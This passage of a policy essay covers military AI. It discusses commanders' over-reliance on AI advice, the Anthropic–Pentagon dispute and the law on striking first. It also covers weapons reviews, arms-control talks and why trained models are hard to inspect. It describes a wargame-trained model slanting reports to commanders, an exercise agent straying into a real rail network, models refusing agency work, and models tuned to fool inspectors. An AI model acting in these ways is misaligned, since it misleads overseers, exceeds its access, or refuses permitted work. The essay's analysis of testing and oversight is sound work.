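0.9(1 − f) + 0.1c

If the software's advice is good 90% of the time, a commander who sometimes overrules it will do better than by always obeying only if the share of bad advice rejected is more than nine times the share of good advice rejected. A commander who rejects half the bad advice and 5% of the good advice makes the right decision 90.5% of the time, hardly better than obeying the software. One who rejects half the bad advice and 10% of the good advice is right only 86% of the time.

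The harm done by each kind of error matters as well as accuracy. If following bad advice does five times as much harm as rejecting good advice, overruling the machine is worthwhile when c is more than 1.8 times f. Sceptical commanders are therefore most valuable for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as destroying the radar. A general instruction to question the machine would be wasteful.

Accountability can help people tell good advice from bad. In a follow-up experiment in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that people who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer of these errors. This is a reason to hold commanders responsible, provided they have the time and information to check the advice.

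The order in which people see information also affects how much they rely on an AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI, for example by making them decide before they saw its answer. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did, but people liked them least. When a commander has a whole evening to decide, Blue's staff could hide the software's ranking until the commander has written down a choice. There probably wouldn't be time for this with eight minutes of missile warning.

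### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI developers also set limits through their contracts and terms of use. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In a February 2026 statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed modelling and simulation, as well as operational planning, among the ways US national-security agencies used Claude. The public record contains no firmer evidence that the US government uses a commercial model to simulate operations. Amodei didn't name the operations or explain how much the results had influenced decisions.

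By then the two sides were negotiating new terms. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The talks failed, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation bars Anthropic from defence contracts and bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. CNBC reported that the US military still used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

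Hegseth made the designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026), but the court had apparently not decided by late November.

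The appeals judges found the department's worry about reliability reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's account of the ruling, describes two pieces of evidence for it. Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms of use, and Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency. The department feared that people could die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation. The majority thought the law covers such a risk even if the supplier means no harm, while the dissenting judge thought it required malicious intent.

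The evidence for that risk is incomplete. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The government also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government version of Claude after deployment. The judges found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Both are true of every company that trains a model for the department, so they can't by themselves explain why Anthropic is riskier than its competitors.

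Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Such limits would exclude much of what Agent Network is for. Most accounts of the talks mention only autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so the two sides may disagree even about what the terms prohibit.

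The department's best argument is that elected governments answer to voters for wars, so a supplier that can forbid an operation takes part in a military decision without that accountability. Amodei accepted in February that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. He also argued that current AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and a developer is well placed to judge how reliable its own product is.

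Seventeen former national-security officials supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing in October. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they warned companies will stop adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them excluded. The officials served under presidents of both parties, though the most prominent signatories worked for Democrats. They also objected that Hegseth announced his decision four days before making the formal determination.

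A workable division of responsibility would let developers say what their models can't do reliably and leave decisions about lawful operations to the government. The department could test a model for refusals before deployment and write any remaining limits into the contract, so that nobody discovers them during a battle. This wouldn't settle an objection of principle, because a company that won't support mass surveillance even when its model would do it well can only decline the contract. The department can then buy from someone else. Excluding the company from other contractors' work goes much further than buying elsewhere.

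Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable a model they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, observers largely see the clause on ending contracts as a response to the Anthropic dispute. The ban on unapproved changes also makes it easier to compare a model before and after wargame training, because the comparison requires a copy that nobody has updated without the agency's knowledge.

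Neither side's preferred contract would have prevented Plan B, because ranking a counter-attack for a commander appears lawful and is neither mass surveillance nor a fully autonomous weapon. The dispute over which tasks the department may give a model doesn't address the transfer hypothesis, which concerns how an earlier task may have changed the model.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't fill that gap either. Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic. According to press reports, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Its reported terms concern how companies manage themselves, so an auditor might examine how OpenAI trains a model but would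 have no obvious right to see what an army did with its own copy on a classified network.

### Proposals for wargames

Ivanka Barzashka, who led a wargaming research group at King's College London, called for ethical oversight of AI in wargames in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023. She was concerned that games can influence real decisions about war without the kind of review that other research with human participants receives. An ethics board could ask who will see the results and whether players know that software is writing Red's moves. The board would also need engineers among its members, because without them it would be less likely to notice that a missile battery was missing from the simulation engine.

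Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a crisis-simulation centre. Such a centre could rerun an important game with a different engine or a different model playing Red, which few commands have the staff to do. If Blue wins with one engine and loses with the other, the commander learns that the result depends on the software. But a single centre could spread its mistakes to everyone who uses it, so it would have to publish its methods or let others check them.

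Requiring a separate approval when a model moves from exercises to operations would address the transfer problem most directly. This fits the department's existing rules. Accreditation covers one stated use, and an agent that goes from playing a game to advising a staff has changed its use. Directive 3000.09 requires new tests when learning changes a weapon. Even the hurried memorandum on drone defences lets officials skip a repeat safety review only if the system, its configuration and its use are all the same.

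The reading time depends on how small an effect the army wants to find. The long test, which can distinguish a 6% rate of slanted summaries from a 5% rate, needs about 24,000 summaries across the original model, the wargame-trained copy and the control. At five minutes each, reading them would take 2,000 hours, or five weeks for ten people. If a new commercial model arrives every 30 days, the results would come too late. Detecting a jump from 2% to 6% would take about 400 summaries from each of the three, and ten people could read all 1,200 in less than two days. It seems practical to run a quick test for large changes before every move into operations and reserve the long test for models that advise on the gravest decisions.

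Secrecy limits who can do the checking. An outside researcher can't read a classified war plan, but cleared staff from another part of government can, and the ministry could still publish how many models it tested, approved and rejected. Trump's memorandum already requires standard testing methods for national-security AI within 120 days, with publication where appropriate. It defines robustness as maintaining performance even outside the intended operating conditions. Those methods could include tests for unwanted behaviour when a model is given a new job, though the definition covers only performance.

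The argument that delay helps rivals is strongest for tools that lose their value quickly. If Red changes its drones' radio signals every few weeks, a jamming program that spends two months in review may be useless when it arrives. The argument is weaker for an AI adviser on whether to strike a nuclear power's radar, because the staff can keep using their existing methods. Red also gains if Blue rushes to install an adviser that misleads Blue's commander. For urgent cases, officials could issue a waiver with an expiry date and keep the untested adviser away from decisions that can't be reversed.

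## International law and agreements between states

A defence ministry can set its own rules for who approves an AI adviser, but those rules can't make it lawful to start a war on the adviser's advice. Suppose Blue's warning system raises its forecast to a 70% chance that Red will attack within ten days. Red's tanks stand in rows near the bridge, and Blue's staff want to bomb them before they move. The law on whether Blue may do this is much older than the software, and lawyers disagree about part of it.

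### When a state may strike first

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against each other. The main exceptions are force that the Security Council authorises and self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, Article 51 allows Blue to use force in self-defence only after Red's attack has begun.

Many lawyers read the right of self-defence slightly more broadly and allow a state to act against an imminent attack, meaning one so close that there is no time to try anything else. This standard comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. British forces crossed from Canada and destroyed it in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice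 of means, and no moment for deliberation".

A broader reading, the "last window of opportunity" test, gives less weight to how soon an attack will come. It allows a state to strike an opponent that has committed itself to attacking if any later response would come too late. Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, defends the test in *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense* (Articles of War) and writes that the United States adopted it more than a decade ago. Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025) that it is not existing law.

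| Reading | When Blue may strike first | What Blue would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Never | That Red's attack has already begun |
| *Caroline* | When an attack is imminent | That no time is left for anything short of force |
| Last window | When Blue is about to lose its last chance to defend itself | That Red has committed itself, and that Blue can't wait |

Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites the same month. Just Security reports that the legal scholar Marko Milanovic considered Israel's attack almost certainly illegal, while the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself.

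When the United States attacked Iran again in 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the threat imminent. According to Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran*, he reasoned that Israel was about to strike and that Iran would probably respond against American bases. This forecast of Iran's reaction to America's own partner may have been correct, but the United States might also have prevented the response by persuading Israel not to strike. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) concludes that the UN Charter has never allowed for preventive self-defence, and that Iran's immediate response fell within Article 51.

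### What a 70% forecast leaves out

In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) expected governments to use machine learning to judge whether an attack was imminent and to improve on wargames in which people play the adversary. They warned against a system that gives only a figure, such as a 90% chance of attack, because leaders might act on it without knowing its basis. A better system would list its evidence, such as satellite images of troop movements and the opponent's past behaviour, so that leaders could see what was missing.

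Blue's 70% forecast does not show whether Red has decided to attack. Red's leader may already have ordered the attack, with an estimated 30% chance that floods will prevent it. Or the leader may be undecided and will attack only if peace talks fail, which has an estimated 70% chance of happening. The forecast is the same in both cases, but Red has committed itself only in the first. Deeks and colleagues add that a state may mass troops as a bluff.

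Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, applied a similar distinction to Israel's June 2025 strikes on Iran. It argued that even on the broad reading, Israel had to show that Iran's leaders had irrevocably decided on a nuclear attack and that the strikes were the last feasible chance to stop it. It found no public evidence of either.

The forecast also gives little indication of when an attack would come. If the risk is constant over the ten days, the chance of an attack on any one day, provided none has come yet, is about 11%, because 1 − 0.3^(1/10) ≈ 0.11. Blue would then have a 55% chance of at least five more days to negotiate, which is hard to reconcile with "no moment for deliberation". If the whole 70% is the chance of an attack tomorrow morning, Blue's case is much stronger.

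Even if an attack is imminent, Blue must separately show that force is necessary, meaning that no reasonable alternative such as talks or sanctions is available, as Roscini (2026) explains in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*. Blue doesn't have to try every alternative first, but it needs good reason to expect that they would fail. If openly reinforcing the bridge would cut the chance of attack from 70% to 15%, bombing the tanks would be hard to justify. Milanovic made this objection to the 2026 attack on Iran, telling Middle East Eye that striking during negotiations was "hardly a defensive act that was strictly necessary".

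It is also unclear how far anyone should trust the 70%. Even if the system had given this forecast ten times and Red had attacked in seven of those cases, the sample would be so small that the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 35% and 93%. Few systems will ever collect even ten cases. Deeks and colleagues point out that there have been relatively few recognised armed attacks since 1945, in circumstances so varied that comparing them may be pointless. Because attacks are rare, most alarms will also be false. An enemy could also plant evidence, for example by faking messages so that Blue retaliates against an innocent third country.

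### Whether better prediction should change the law

The law does not specify how probable an attack must be before a state may strike. Roscini writes that Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard argued in 2022 that if AI predicts attacks better than people can, lawyers should widen the idea of imminence to match. An AI might predict that a particular head of state will eventually invade a neighbour, and removing that leader early could save many lives.

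Roscini replies that this mistakes probability for certainty. A chess program can work through moves and countermoves because the rules limit them, but a crisis between states has no such limits. He adds that even if the forecast were certain, the further away the attack is, the more time Blue has to prevent it peacefully, so force is harder to call necessary. Better forecasting may therefore weaken the case for striking first by giving earlier warning. Supporters of the last-window test could answer that Red might use the time to move its tanks into shelters that Blue can't destroy. That is a real difficulty, but Blue would need evidence about the shelters, which isn't in the forecast.

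Even if the law allowed Blue to strike first, it would limit the targets. In what Roscini describes as the mainstream view, the response must be proportionate to the aim of stopping the attack. Striking tanks and fuel depots near the bridge would probably meet that test. Destroying Red's early-warning radar, as in Plan B, is much harder to justify as a way to stop tanks from crossing a river.

Blue also remains responsible for what it does on the software's advice. Deeks and colleagues argue that a state answers for its algorithms as it does for its officials, so it can't excuse itself by saying that nobody could foresee the output. But they think a state that tested its system properly and monitored it might make an honest mistake without breaking the law. Roscini cites a less forgiving judgment by the International Court of Justice, which called the necessity requirement "strict and objective".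 If a court applied those words literally, careful testing wouldn't excuse Blue for bombing a neighbour that had never planned to attack.

In cyber conflict, software may respond before any official reads a forecast. Deeks and colleagues warn that two automated defences could draw their countries into an armed conflict without either government immediately knowing. They recommend that an automatic response only stop the incoming attack and alert a person who can decide what happens next.

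### Reviewing software as if it were a weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to decide whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies from a weapon's study and development through to its adoption. States don't have to publish their findings. The United States isn't a party, but it reviews weapons under its own rules.

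Article 36 plainly covers a missile whose guidance software was trained in a simulator. Lawyers can argue either way about advisory software that ranks targets. The case for covering it is that "means or method" is broader than "weapon" and that a ranking may determine who is killed. Whether such software counts as a weapon can also depend on how people use it. Roscini cites Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun, who argue that a decision-support system in effect becomes an autonomous weapon when its operator passively approves whatever it recommends.

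One argument against reviewing advisory software is that it harms nobody until a commander gives an order, and the commander already has to obey the law of war. Limiting reviews to software that picks out particular targets, as the American directive does, would also keep the work manageable. But Blue's forecasting system would still escape review, even though its 70% forecast might lead to a war. Weapons reviewers generally consider whether an army could lawfully use something in war, not whether the war should begin.

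Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, which raises the question of whether a retrained weapon counts as new. Retraining can completely change a drone's behaviour without changing its airframe or explosives, which is a good reason to review it again. But if a review takes three months and a new version arrives every month, the army will always be using software that is either out of date or unreviewed. As a compromise, lawyers could approve a set of limits and tests, and review a retrained version only if it exceeds the limits or gives different test results. This would miss any change that the tests don't cover. An agent used only in exercises would need no review until the army decided to fight with it, and reviewers would then need records of its training.

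### REAIM and the United Nations

The broadest talks on military AI take place at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands started with South Korea in 2023. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action in The Hague that year. A similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not. These documents are not legally binding, and they deal with military AI in general, so they apply to simulation and planning as well as weapons.

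The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on military AI in December 2024, with Russia and North Korea voting against. According to the passage Roscini quotes, international law applies "throughout all stages of the life cycle" of military AI, which would include training in a simulator. In practice this adds little, because no existing rule specifies what an army's agent may learn there.

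States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the talks concern systems that select and attack targets without human intervention. That definition excludes Blue's wargames, forecasts and AI adviser. The talks would cover an agent trained in a simulator only once someone had put it in such a weapon.

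The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Its members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed starting formal treaty negotiations. Under the treaty's consensus rule, a single objection can block a proposal. Russia's objections to procedure also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

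The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people and on those that behave unpredictably. The ban on unpredictable weapons would matter for agents that learn in simulators, because good behaviour there may not carry over to a real battlefield. States would first have to agree how to measure predictability.

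Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for negotiations. In the 1990s, governments frustrated by the CCW wrote a separate treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. It has well over 100 parties, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons could easily end the same way, with strong rules that apply mostly to countries with few such weapons.

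### Human control of nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. Both statements are political commitments with no provision for inspections.

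A government can keep such a promise and still rely heavily on AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe an American plan for a command network in which AI organises and analyses incoming information. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command and communications into the network. A president could still make the final decision, which RYaN also left to people, but software could have chosen nearly everything on the president's screen.

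Roscini recalls the officer on a Soviet submarine who refused to authorise a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American depth charges were exploding nearby, but this alarming evidence of war didn't convince him. An officer who sees only a percentage has no evidence to question.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments. Neither quoted statement defines an incident, so it is unclear whether an attack that spread from a military exercise would count as one.

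In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let each side warn the other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that officials hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The next round of talks was due that month, but neither government seems to have reported a meeting by late November.

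In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country might trigger a call on the channel. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.

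### Why a trained model is hard to inspect

The United States and the Soviet Union could check each other's missiles because missiles are physical objects. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors used a detector to tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

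No such measurement exists for a model trained to deceive an opponent. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. If Red deletes one copy in front of inspectors, they still can't tell whether it has others. Inspectors can use a digital fingerprint to prove that two files are identical, but not that Red's army uses the file it showed them.

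Blue has to keep its test questions secret, because Red can train the model to pass any questions it sees in advance. But if Blue's inspectors can run secret questions freely, they may also discover how to defeat Red's system, as researchers did with KataGo, so Red has good reason to refuse the tests even if it is complying with the agreement.

A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, and a short prompt can make it much less aggressive. Red could use such a prompt during the inspection and remove it afterwards. Even if Red didn't cheat, inspectors would need about 30,000 answers with no misbehaviour to be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than one answer in 10,000, and the result would hold only for the kinds of question they had asked. Researchers are trying to read a model's dispositions directly from its internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these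 methods can't yet give evidence that experts would generally accept.

### What more modest agreements could achieve

Some agreements, such as one on incident notification, would be useful without any inspection of the model. In the railway exercise, Blue's agent follows a forgotten cable into Red's real network and stops the trains. A call from Blue within the hour might keep Red from treating this as the start of a war. But Blue has to know what happened, and OpenAI took a week to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face. Red also has to believe the call, even though an attacker would have good reason to make the same one. If states regularly and honestly reported minor incidents, their reports of serious ones would be more credible, which is an argument for a low reporting threshold.

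Shared test methods require even less trust. Blue and Red could jointly design a test for whether wargame training makes a model slant its reports, then each run it in private. Neither could prove its result to the other, but both would gain, since neither wants a model that misleads its own commanders. They would have to be more careful with tests of hacking skill, because a good one can also be used to train a model to hack.

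Limits on connecting AI to weapons would offer the most protection. States could require two people to turn keys in a launch circuit that no software can bypass. Inspectors could check the wiring directly instead of relying on an AI model's answers. This would suit nuclear missile silos, which are few and can't move. It wouldn't work well for drones, because a software update can switch thousands of them from human control to autonomous operation overnight with no visible change. Inspections would also need a treaty, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Notification could begin sooner, since Washington and Beijing have both announced a channel for it. Bessent has also spoken of exchanging test methods, but that would need Beijing's agreement.
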